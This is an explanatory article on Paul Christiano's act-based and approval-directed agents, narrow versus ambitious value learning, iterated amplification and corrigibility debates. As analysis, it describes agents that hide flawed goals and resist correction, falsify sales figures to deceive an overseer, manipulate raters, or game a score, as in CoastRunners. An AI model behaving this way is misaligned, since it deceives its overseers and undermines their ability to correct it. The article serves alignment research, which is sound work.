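# Act-based agents and the distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning

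## Approval-directed agents and two meanings of "learn what I want", 2014–2015

An act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action according to the short-term preferences of the person it works for, such as what that person wants done next. The term comes from Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It grew out of a discussion of value learning, in which an AI system tries to infer what a person cares about from what they do and say, because writing it all down looks hopeless. In 2015 Christiano pointed out that "an AI that learns what I want" can mean two different machines. An ambitious value learner aims to learn a person's long-term values well enough to pursue them without further guidance, while a narrow value learner aims to learn what the person is trying to do now.

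Both respond to a worry about goal-directed agents, which choose actions by how well the expected outcomes serve a goal, whether or not it is the goal their makers had in mind. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states in its abstract that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit human intentions poorly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a small real case in a footnote, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the course, the AI player exploited a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles.

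A boat going in circles does little harm. But a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to keep that goal, since a corrected agent would do less to serve it, and a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. So a small mistake at the start can become permanent.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's first alternative was an agent without a goal. His December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and his overseer Hugh, the human whose judgment Arthur follows. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. About a year later, Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* expressed the rule in symbols. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), which measures how good the operator would consider the action upon reflection. A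 goal-directed agent instead maximizes a utility function U, which scores outcomes.

Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh does not have to spend his days giving them and can oversee many agents. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate a choice after considering it for hours, even if the real Hugh would have to make that choice in seconds.

It matters a great deal when the imagined Hugh does his rating. In an example with made-up numbers, Hugh runs an online shop that is losing orders, and Arthur can respond in one of three ways.

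| Action | Hugh's rating on considering the action beforehand | Hugh's rating after its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault in the payment page that Hugh already suspects | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Replace the whole checkout with a design Hugh cannot follow, which happens to work very well | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Falsify the sales figures so that Hugh believes orders have doubled | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximizes the rating Hugh gives afterwards will falsify the figures, because Hugh will be looking at the false numbers and will be delighted. An agent that maximizes the rating Hugh gives beforehand will repair the payment page, because Hugh does not want anyone to falsify his accounts and would say so. Falsifying the figures gets a high rating by deceiving Hugh, and if he rates the action beforehand, the deception comes too late to affect his rating.

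This protection can also lead to a worse choice. Without the manipulative option, the after-the-fact rule picks the new checkout, which is best for the shop, while the beforehand rule still picks the modest repair. Christiano conceded the general point that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of the decisions, because an action has to look good to both. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good moves.

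Christiano's remedy was to make Hugh a more capable judge. The imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge much smaller decisions. If he rates each choice about which lines of play to explore, instead of rating the final move, billions of well-judged choices may add up to a player far better than Hugh. Arthur can also help Hugh oversee a more powerful successor. No working system based on these ideas existed in 2014, and Christiano described himself as only "cautiously optimistic" that such an agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one.

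*Abstract approval-direction* gave a better argument that Hugh can cope. A person judging a whole future might have to evaluate billions of years of history in worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, but to judge an action they need to know only what the AI system knows. If an agent must pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think, rather than where it actually is. This is a much smaller job, but it assumes that people can come to understand everything their AI system understands, which Christiano listed as an open question.

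Arthur's behavior also depends on how Hugh assigns his ratings. Christiano imagined Arthur in front of a bridge that, as far as Arthur can tell, has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by giving risky behavior lower ratings because it is risky, or by making his ratings reflect what is at stake. Suppose he gives an illustrative 0.995 to turning back unnecessarily. Turning back then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505, slightly higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur turns back.

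The design was attractive because of how it would behave when somebody made a mistake. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Christiano argued, Arthur would just behave in a lackadaisical way, and Hugh would soon notice. A goal-directed agent with a carelessly specified goal would pursue the flawed goal with all its skill and would have a motive to conceal the flaw. The design also commits its makers to very little in advance. In a situation no one foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of, which can include changing Arthur's own design or asking the real Hugh.

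Christiano acknowledged two gaps in the protection against manipulation. The first arises in a version of the design where Arthur learns to predict Hugh's ratings from examples, which Hugh sometimes supplies well after the action. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its future reward, would try to manipulate whoever enters the reward. Christiano held that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh, because Arthur only picks the action with the highest predicted rating. But what Arthur does now affects Hugh's later ratings, so the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, and Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high. The second gap arises when a real person rates proposed actions, because a strong enough search will find proposals that distort the person's judgment as soon as the person reads them. In the shop, the search could find a description of the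 falsified accounts so artful that Hugh approves on reading it. Christiano reported that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

Arthur's internal reasoning might also be goal-directed, since Arthur may run calculations because they help predict Hugh. Christiano suggested applying the same rule to these internal steps, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Such an agent would not search for errors in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh would not approve of that search. Christiano left open whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way, and thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

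### The two ends of the spectrum

An approval-directed agent needs to know what Hugh would think of an action, but not what he ultimately values. In October 2015, Christiano made the same distinction within value learning in a short post, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describing the two approaches as extremes of a spectrum.

At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing the person's goals if the person died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared. It might spend months or years on subgoals the person would never have chosen, because it had concluded that these better served what the person really wants.

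At the narrow end, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values that a person is acting on, an instrumental value being something the person wants for the sake of something else. It learns that the user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and would like not to inconvenience anyone, or that the user wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct the user's errors, but only errors that the user would be able to recognize as errors. It does not set off after wildly different short-term goals on the theory that these would serve the user better in the end. (Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later gave both terms other definitions in *What is narrow value learning?*.)

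Christiano had the impression that people who worked on AI safety for its own sake mostly thought about ambitious value learning, while researchers with practical aims mostly thought about the narrow kind. Both groups used the same words, so it was easy to miss that they were describing different projects.

### Why unlimited computing power does not help

Ambitious value learning is hard partly because people do not have settled answers for a machine to find. They often contradict themselves when asked how to balance their own welfare against that of others, or which activities they really want to pursue as opposed to enjoy in the moment. Christiano doubted that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many such cases. An ambitious learner would also have to extrapolate to questions that hardly anyone has faced, such as population ethics (how to value futures with different numbers of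 people), which kinds of creatures matter, and what to do with unforeseen technologies.

About six months earlier, in a post on what he called the easy goal inference problem, Christiano had argued against the hope that enough data and computing power would solve this. "Goal inference" here means value learning, as he later explained, and the post assumed that the aim was to do much better than humans. The problem is "easy" because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this version of the problem remained wide open.

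The table allows perfect prediction of the person, and therefore perfect imitation, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a machine has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. A model of human error has to come from somewhere else, which is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair."

The usual error model in this field, noisy rationality, assumes that a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely and mistakes are random. But people also repeatedly err in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student misjudged how long the work would take, as people regularly do, and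 it would be silly to infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. A model that treats all errors as random noise cannot represent this kind of misjudgment.

A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have skillfully thrown the game. The moves are identical in both cases, but a machine designed to help the player would have to do opposite things. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, objected that no sensible observer would think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose and failing when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Stuart Armstrong granted this in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, but replied that he himself had tried to lose to his young daughter and failed. He wanted her to win without noticing that he was helping, and sometimes he could not get her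 to see the trick. The two games differ in context, and an observer has to know already what that context means.

Watching someone for longer, or asking them, may not reveal what they want either. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong describes Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may think she has the better cards and want the money. Or she may think Bob has the better cards and want to lose, because winning would put him in a good mood and she hopes to take him home. People have good reasons to lie about both poker strategy and sexual interest, so asking Alice might not help.

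Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a theorem. A person's policy, π, is what the person does in every situation. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants, and the planner, *p*, is the process that turns wants into behavior, with all its biases. Then *p*(R) = π, but we can observe only π. For any R, some planner produces the observed behavior. If −*p* is the planner that turns each reward function into the policy *p* would produce from its negative, then (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π. As in the chess example, a person who competently pursues R behaves identically to a person who pursues −R and fails at it as completely as possible.

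Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing both takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest pairs are also absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, and so never makes a mistake. A sensible account of a person needs far more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it affects them less for wine.

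The claims about the reversed pair and the absurd pairs hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Even without it, the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot determine a person's values, since it leaves those values and their exact negation roughly tied.

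People routinely infer each other's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that to do this, people must share assumptions about which actions reflect desires and which are mistakes, and that observation alone could not supply those assumptions. Armstrong later suggested that language models had learned them from human text. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and it answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, it answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning.

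This makes the theorem much less of a problem in everyday cases. It helps less at the ambitious end, where the learner must decide about situations in which people have no shared assumptions for it to absorb. Armstrong noted that we have no definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future scenario. Christiano had similarly argued in 2015 that a simple error model can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

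### The case for the narrow end

Christiano thought narrow value learning would go further than it first appears, even though a learner that only helps with appointments and bugs might seem to miss the point. He accepted that a clever enough machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than any human, and that people will want to use those plans.

One reason is that some instrumental goals are very large. People want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A narrow learner could pursue these goals as cleverly as it could, so it would not necessarily fall behind a less scrupulous competitor, and whatever it acquired would stay under human control. It would need a robust understanding of concepts like "meaningful control", but it would not have to settle questions on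 which people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking as circumstances changed. An ambitious learner may not preserve human control in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that an agent that maximizes an imperfectly rational person's inferred reward can do better by overriding that person's choices. Still, the narrow approach depends heavily on the machine learning "meaningful control" correctly, and defining "meaningful" raises some of the same problems about what people really want.

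Christiano also thought that a machine could help people deliberate even if it had not learned what conclusion they should reach. People thinking through a hard question make mistakes that work against their immediate aims, such as forgetting a consideration they meant to weigh. A system that has learned those aims can catch such mistakes. People could combine this help with plenty of time and a large community of advisors, then define a valuable outcome as one they would judge valuable after such a process. On this view, narrow learning might eventually supply the long-term values that ambitious learning tries to infer directly.

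Christiano's last defense is bootstrapping. People who work with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. If so, they may need only an assistant that serves their short-term goals, because the long-term thinking happens in the collaboration. This is close to the idea that Arthur helps Hugh become a better overseer, and Christiano said his arguments here were mostly the same as those for approval-directed agents and for machines that mimic people. He later grouped all three designs as act-based agents.

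He argued that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss narrow value learning as irrelevant to their main problem. He expected it to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, though he added that the relationship between the two problems was not yet well understood. He also wrote that it was "not clear" that anything short of the maximally ambitious approach could solve the problem that matters in the end.

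## Act-based agents and the case for their robustness, 2015–2017

Christiano gave his designs a common name in *Act-based agents*, a post on Arbital, a website where AI safety researchers wrote and debated explanatory articles. The post is undated there, but Christiano mentions having recently discussed narrow value learners, which suggests late 2015 or early 2016. By June 2017 he was using the term as a matter of course in another post, *Corrigibility*. He credited the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the idea's main critics.

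The term "act-based agents" covers approval-directed agents (such as Arthur), narrow value learners, and imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do. Christiano argued that all of them serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences. He thought this feature deserved more attention because it seemed to make the agents robust to mistakes.

### How each design picks an action

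Christiano stated the rules in words, but they also go easily into symbols, with *a* for an action:

| Design | Which action it takes | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed agent | The one whose expected outcome best serves its goal | The *a* that maximizes E[U(outcome of *a*)] |
| Approval-directed agent | The one the overseer would rate highest on considering it | The *a* that maximizes E[V(*a*)] |
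| Imitation learner | The one the user would tell it to take | *a* = h(*s*), the instruction it predicts the user would give in situation *s* |
| Narrow value learner | The one the user would prefer, given the user's current aims | The *a* that maximizes E[W(*a*)], where W measures how well *a* fits those aims |

Most of these agents try to maximize a score, but only the goal-directed agent scores outcomes, which may be decades away. The imitation learner does not maximize a score.

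Suppose a customer of Hugh's shop complains that a parcel arrived broken. A profit-maximizing agent would look for whatever response makes the most money in the long run, even one Hugh would hate. An approval-directed agent would predict how Hugh would rate a refund, a replacement or an apology. An imitation learner would predict that Hugh would tell it to send another parcel, and do so. A narrow value learner would have learned from Hugh's behavior that he likes to settle complaints the same day and keep his regular customers, and would choose a response that fits. The three act-based agents would probably all send a replacement. But if Hugh would carelessly use the customer's old address, the imitation learner would too. The other two could avoid the mistake, since Hugh would recognize it as one.

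### Where "narrow" stops

Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what separates act-based agents from traditional rational agents. He gave the example of a machine choosing a move in a chess game. He might think castling looks best, and he might also want to keep his bishop, win the game, have people respect his research team, and live a fulfilling life. All of these preferences bear on the move, and each is longer-term than the one before. He could also have even shorter-term preferences, about single steps in the reasoning that produces the move.

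A machine that serves a chess player's preference for castling can only castle. One that serves his preference for winning might distract his opponent, and one that serves his wish for a fulfilling life might decide that he should give up chess. Christiano did not know where along this range a machine becomes an ambitious value learner, or at what scale errors stop being harmless or learning stops being feasible. This is a gap in his case for act-based agents, which depends on staying at the narrow end.

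### Why a rough model of people might be enough

The case starts from the idea that an agent can avoid the worst actions while knowing very little about humans. Even with only the vaguest understanding of them, it can predict that Hugh would not approve of an action that kills him, would not order it, and has no current aim that his death would serve. All of the act-based designs would therefore reject the action. In 2017 Christiano added that an agent does not need a very accurate model to predict that people don't want their robot to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. If an agent gets these things wrong, either its model of people is terrible or something is wrong with the whole framework.

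An agent whose model of Hugh is only moderately bad might be wrong about which suppliers he trusts, how he likes to word his emails, and many other things. If it still knows that he wants it to ask about important decisions and not to manipulate him, it will ask, and his answers will gradually correct its errors. A goal-directed agent with as many errors in its goal has a reason to protect them from correction. Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences at the center of a large crater of good-enough ones. He wrote that "we just need to land in the crater," since all the interpretations in it lead to the same place in the long run.

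This works only if the agent still knows that Hugh wants to be asked and does not want to be manipulated, whatever else it gets wrong.

Christiano wanted the agent to learn nearly everything else in the same way. In another exchange on Arbital, he imagined a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. An act-based agent treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would want the cars painted but would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the agent should also learn to avoid such effects. Yudkowsky expected some of these lessons to be hard to learn and wanted researchers to solve those problems themselves. Christiano regarded this as an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle it before it mattered, since a simple system might learn the concept perfectly just because its test problems were the same kind as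 its training problems.

### Whether a learned predictor can be trusted

Yudkowsky also doubted that the crucial predictions would be as easy for a machine as they are for us. A system trained to predict Hugh might generalize that humans take, and approve of, whatever action maximizes expected utility. It would have to supply its own notion of utility, which would differ slightly from Hugh's. It might then kill him because doing so maximized utility under that notion, and confidently predict that he would approve.

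Yudkowsky illustrated this kind of error with ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person sees this as a stupid mistake, but it is a reasonable guess given what the AI has seen.

Christiano replied that it is objectively a bad prediction that Hugh would approve of his own death, so the only question is how hard it is to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He took seriously the possibility that it looks comically bad to us only because we are humans predicting humans. But he thought that judging whether a plan misleads someone is a fairly easy prediction problem, much easier than inventing a plan that deceives them. He also expected better predictors to make fewer such mistakes, and there to be plenty of evidence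 about this long before it became critical.

The evidence supports Christiano on ordinary cases. A model that can tell when Kasparov would rather please his daughter than beat her, as GPT-3 could in Armstrong's example, can probably also tell whether people want to die. This is only weak evidence about situations that differ from everything in the training data in a way that only a human would see. Christiano set this problem aside in his 2017 argument, which he said mostly applied to situations like those in training. For other situations, he hoped that adversarial training would help. In this method, people or machines search for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them.

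Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on Arbital. If an agent draws its actions from roughly the range of things humans do, actions near the good ones will probably be good too. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action will find actions far outside that range, where the predictor may be badly wrong.

Suppose an agent can choose among a billion actions, and its predictor gives the highest ratings to a hundred that are terrible. An agent that picks at random has a one in ten million chance of choosing a terrible action, but an agent that picks the highest-rated action will always choose one. Carey mentioned a compromise, quantilizing, in which the agent picks at random from the best-rated fraction of ordinary actions. If it draws from the top 1%, or ten million actions, it has a one in 100,000 chance of choosing a terrible one.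 That risk may still be too high for an agent that makes many decisions a second.

Carey's objection applies to approval-directed agents and narrow value learners because both maximize an objective. It does not apply to imitation learners, though they copy the user's mistakes. The designs that Christiano grouped together are therefore not equally robust.

Some people also suspect that approval-directed agents are really goal-directed agents whose goal is approval. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects statements of this doubt and Christiano's answers. One answer is that the agent searches over single actions, not long sequences. To brainwash Hugh, it would need a chain of steps each of which he would rate highly, and such chains should be rare. Rice points out that this answer depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me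 stay in control" as a single action, and an action that large could involve a lot of scheming.

The suspicion is mathematically correct, since the agent does maximize something. But if Hugh rates actions beforehand, the agent gains nothing by deceiving him later. It can still benefit from errors in its prediction of the rating, which is Carey's problem again. Christiano's main answer was to make the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too.

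This problem was still unsolved in March 2026, when Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how AI systems might resemble the human brain, returned to the idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. No human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans a capable agent would consider, so some learned substitute has to do it, and Byrnes asked what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's.

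Byrnes found a working example of the approval-directed trick in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and wants Hugh's good opinion. Alex could get it by fooling Hugh, but as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it and so dislikes it too. If brains can work this way, the trick is at least compatible with general intelligence. People do sometimes deceive their heroes, though, and Byrnes granted that other motives can outweigh this one. One commenter worried that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Byrnes offered no plan for turning the analogy into a safe machine.

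### The limits of the user's foresight

The limit on Arthur's chess applies to all act-based agents, which have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thought this was partly why they are robust. If people cannot understand how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An imitation of its current supervisor cannot evaluate this plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the words mean.

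So the users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. Christiano thought this less demanding than it sounds, because people can delegate decisions to humans they trust as well as get help from AI. He also thought it would be fine if a person took days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. But an AI that takes three seconds per decision makes 86,400 decisions in the three days a person takes to evaluate one. The agent would have to predict nearly all of the evaluations, which makes the quality of the predictor matter even more. Christiano meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when people could reconsider it.

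His method for keeping the overseer ahead of the machine became iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It begins with a system, A₀, that has learned to do roughly what Hugh would do. Hugh then gets many copies of A₀ as assistants. In the shop, he gave a low rating to a new checkout because he could not follow the design. Now one copy can trace what happens when a bank declines a card, another can look for security holes, and a third can explain their findings to him. Hugh with his assistants can judge the checkout much better than Hugh alone, and this step is the amplification. In the distillation step, training produces a new system, A₁, that gives quickly the answers that Hugh and his assistants reach slowly. Then Hugh gets copies of A₁, and the process repeats:

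Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Hugh, Aₙ))

Hugh oversees each new system with the help of a team of its predecessors, so he should be able to catch its mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the result as a hierarchy of approval-directed agents that makes the approvals of the human at the top more accurate. Byrnes does not think that any of the IDA algorithms would work very well, and wanted to keep the approval-directed idea without them.

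Even if each round works, small errors could accumulate. If every round makes the system misjudge what Hugh wants in another 2% of cases, then after twenty rounds it will misjudge what he wants in 40% of cases.

### Corrigibility

Christiano responded to this problem in *Corrigibility*. He called an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its errors, stay informed, make better decisions, and remain in effective control. Other researchers often used the word more narrowly, for behavior such as respecting an off switch.

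Christiano argued that an act-based agent needs no special machinery to be corrigible. Hugh's short-term preferences include a preference that his agent be corrigible. When he presses the off button, the agent turns off because that is what he prefers. If people are generally unhappy with how corrigible their agent is, the agent is by definition mistaken about their preferences, though people later disputed what "preferences" means here. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost all AI systems will protect their goals from modification. Christiano thought act-based agents were generally an exception, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals.

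An agent might learn Hugh's long-term values and cooperate with him because cooperation serves them. If it learned those values slightly wrong, it would want a different future from the one Hugh wants and would have a reason to resist him. The act-based agent is corrigible directly, so a slight error about Hugh's other wishes does not give it a reason to resist.

Christiano also claimed that corrigibility tends to improve itself. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, errors included. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, because even an agent that poorly understands what Hugh wants can tell that he would like it to understand him better. If each round in the example above also repairs half of the errors left over from the round before, the error rate goes from 2% to 3% to 3.5%, and never reaches 4%. Christiano concluded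 that alignment is a broad target, and that researchers should worry mainly about failures big enough to make a system miss it entirely.

Yudkowsky wanted a principle of corrigibility simple enough for people to formalize and check. Otherwise, he argued, a system that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than humans might later reconsider the principle and do something extreme. Christiano replied that the system would have learned corrigibility as part of how it reasons, rather than as a principle it could reconsider. But he granted that anything a system learns can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that learned corrigibility does not protect against this.

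Byrnes objected in an earlier debate with Rohin Shah that the repair process can also break. Nobody can measure corrigibility well enough to train for it at every step, so the system has to monitor itself, and the changes that come with learning may damage the monitoring or the wish to be corrigible. Byrnes imagined an AI that is devoted to its supervisor and learns how much she loves her best friend. It comes to care about the friend too, and resolves to obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. The exception seems harmless and may never come up, but the AI is no longer corrigible.

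Shah replied that any goal can drift like this, including the goal of making money, so drift is no special reason to doubt corrigibility. He also thought it was wrong to treat an intelligent agent's changes to itself as if they were random. His example was that there are far more ways to break a glass than to use it properly, yet most of the glasses in his house are intact. Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but replied that people had offered corrigibility as a solution to it, and that an agent can want to keep its goals and still fail. In the example, if the repair rate falls from a half to zero, the errors start to accumulate again, and the system may no longer want anyone to fix them.

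Max Harms, who in June 2024 proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, agreed with Christiano that a nearly corrigible system would probably help people make it fully corrigible. But he denied that training a system to satisfy people's local preferences will automatically make it corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which restates the proposal, gives cases that show the difference. In one, an agent believes that its principal, the person it works for, needs groceries. A corrigible agent might suggest a trip to the store but would not buy the groceries on its own initiative, while an agent that only wants to satisfy preferences might well buy them, since the principal would probably be pleased.

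In another case, the principal is tired of hearing that the agent has closed the refrigerator door and tells it to be quieter. The corrigible agent worries that silence could leave the principal with less control than they want. It asks for a few minutes to discuss this, waits half an hour because the principal is busy, and works out with them which updates are worth an interruption and which can go in a written note.

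Christiano could answer that people want to stay informed, so a good act-based agent would have the same worry. But people also want some peace and quiet, and he had claimed only that such an agent will be corrigible "if we want it to be." If Hugh cares more about convenience than control, an act-based agent will give him convenience. Harms wanted an agent that protects Hugh's control anyway, and tried to capture this in a formal measure, but later reported that the attempt "failed catastrophically." For now, a system would have to learn the difference from people's judgments of cases like the groceries, much as an act-based agent would.

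## How the terms were redefined, 2018–2019

Whether an act-based agent is safe depends on what counts as a person's preferences, and Christiano's early posts could be read in several ways on this point. The terms "narrow" and "ambitious" were also unclear. Rohin Shah redefined both in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts that ran from late 2018 to February 2019 and included Christiano's 2015 post on the two terms. In September 2019 Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pressed him to say what he meant by "short-term preferences".

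### Shah's definitions

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah describes ambitious value learning as a proposed solution to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior we want from an AI system. He treats getting a real machine to compute that behavior as a separate problem, so he allows hopelessly impractical schemes that assume unlimited computing power and data. The system learns an explicit utility function from human behavior and maximizes its expected value. If the function captures what people care about, the system can make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves.

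Shah imagined collecting data by putting a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and recording what they did. This assumes away some serious practical problems, so a method could satisfy Shah's definition completely and still be dangerous to use. For example, a machine might act on its utility function before it has finished learning it, or the function might go wrong in circumstances unlike those it was learned from.

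One reader objected that a person with a different past is a different person, perhaps with different values, so the recordings might not add up to one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today, with their real memories, and simulating only what happens next. But Shah agreed that even someone's considered goals may depend on which moral arguments they happen to hear. If Hugh hears only a convincing argument for giving his profits away, he may end up with different values than if he had heard only an equally convincing one for leaving them to his children.

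The reader also proposed that the AI learn in two stages. It would first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, for example with time to think and no one manipulating them, and then learn their values only from people living that way. Shah replied that this still assumes people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most assumptions about human error, but that people who say they want no manipulation might be better off if an AI argued with them about their values. The reader accepted this, and said they wanted protection from manipulation only because they did not know how to let an AI do it safely.

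In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defined the term by what the system does, which is to produce the behavior people want in some limited domain, without the expectation that it will behave well in new circumstances. Christiano had defined it by what the system learns, namely a person's current subgoals and instrumental values. Under Shah's definition, an approval-directed agent is a narrow value learner, and so is an imitation learner, even if nothing inside it represents a preference. Christiano treated both as separate kinds of act-based agent, alongside narrow value learning. When a commenter pointed this out, Shah said he had reused the term on purpose because he thought both definitions described the same thing, since a good enough imitator of a person would have to learn that person's instrumental goals anyway.

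The methods that Shah grouped under one name can behave very differently. Suppose Hugh answers half of his customers' complaints with a standard refund and half with a personal letter, and a machine can reproduce only the refunds. If it copies his actions, it will send nonsense to half of the customers. If it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function from behavior, it could infer from Hugh's refunds that refunds are acceptable and send one to everyone. A commenter on Shah's post made this argument in general terms. Shah added that a system that learns from people's preferences about behavior can outperform them, because people can often judge behavior they couldn't produce themselves.

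Under Shah's definition, a system that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, while one that works out the person's life goals and helps achieve them is very general. A narrow value learner whose domain included every possible situation would behave well everywhere, and Shah admitted, with some annoyance, that this amounts to an ambitious value learner plus a way of producing the behavior. On Christiano's spectrum, a system becomes more ambitious by serving longer-term preferences, so a scheduling assistant that worked for every profession in every country would be fairly general by Shah's measure but still narrow by Christiano's.

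### Why a utility function is optional

Shah wanted to show that ambitious value learning was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for." But a popular argument held that researchers had no alternative. It begins with coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility follows a strategy worse than another it could have chosen. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink it started with, three pence poorer. People should not be able to exploit a much more intelligent AI this way, since it would notice the trick too. The argument concludes that such an AI must look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and that the utility function is the only thing left for its makers to get right.

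Shah answered that every possible agent maximizes some utility function. For any rule for choosing actions, let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the rule would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the rule is, following it maximizes U. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind, but it has no reason to gather resources or resist its makers. So we can't tell whether an AI is dangerous from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

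He still thought AI could be dangerous. He expected people to build goal-directed systems, and thought the usual worries would apply to an AI that explicitly maximized a simple utility function. But if advanced AI will be goal-directed because people build it that way, rather than because mathematics requires it, people can also try to build something else, such as systems that follow human norms or larger systems that use narrow learners as parts.

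Grace (2021) disagreed, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments do show a pressure on AI to consistently pursue favored outcomes. Shah replied that they work well enough for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but that such an agent is goal-directed from the start. Yudkowsky later objected that training which grades an AI by later outcomes will weed out behavior that goes in circles. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI from that kind of training, which is now common, but it depends on how people train AI and not on coherence alone. Shah came to think that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, was more likely to produce very capable AI than he had believed, and that powerful systems were therefore more likely to be goal-directed. Other designs are still possible, but developers may have to give up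 a method that works to get them.

### Steering by feedback

To replace ambitious value learning, narrow value learning has to keep working as people and their circumstances change. Shah compared ambitious value learning to driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a self-driving car without sensors. Someone would have to predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car, then compute each turn of the wheel in advance. Similarly, an ambitious value learner needs a utility function that gives the right answer in every future situation. A car with sensors can correct its course as it drives. Shah concluded that an AI that has learned only a person's current instrumental values needs continuing information about what people want if it acts on its own for a very long time.

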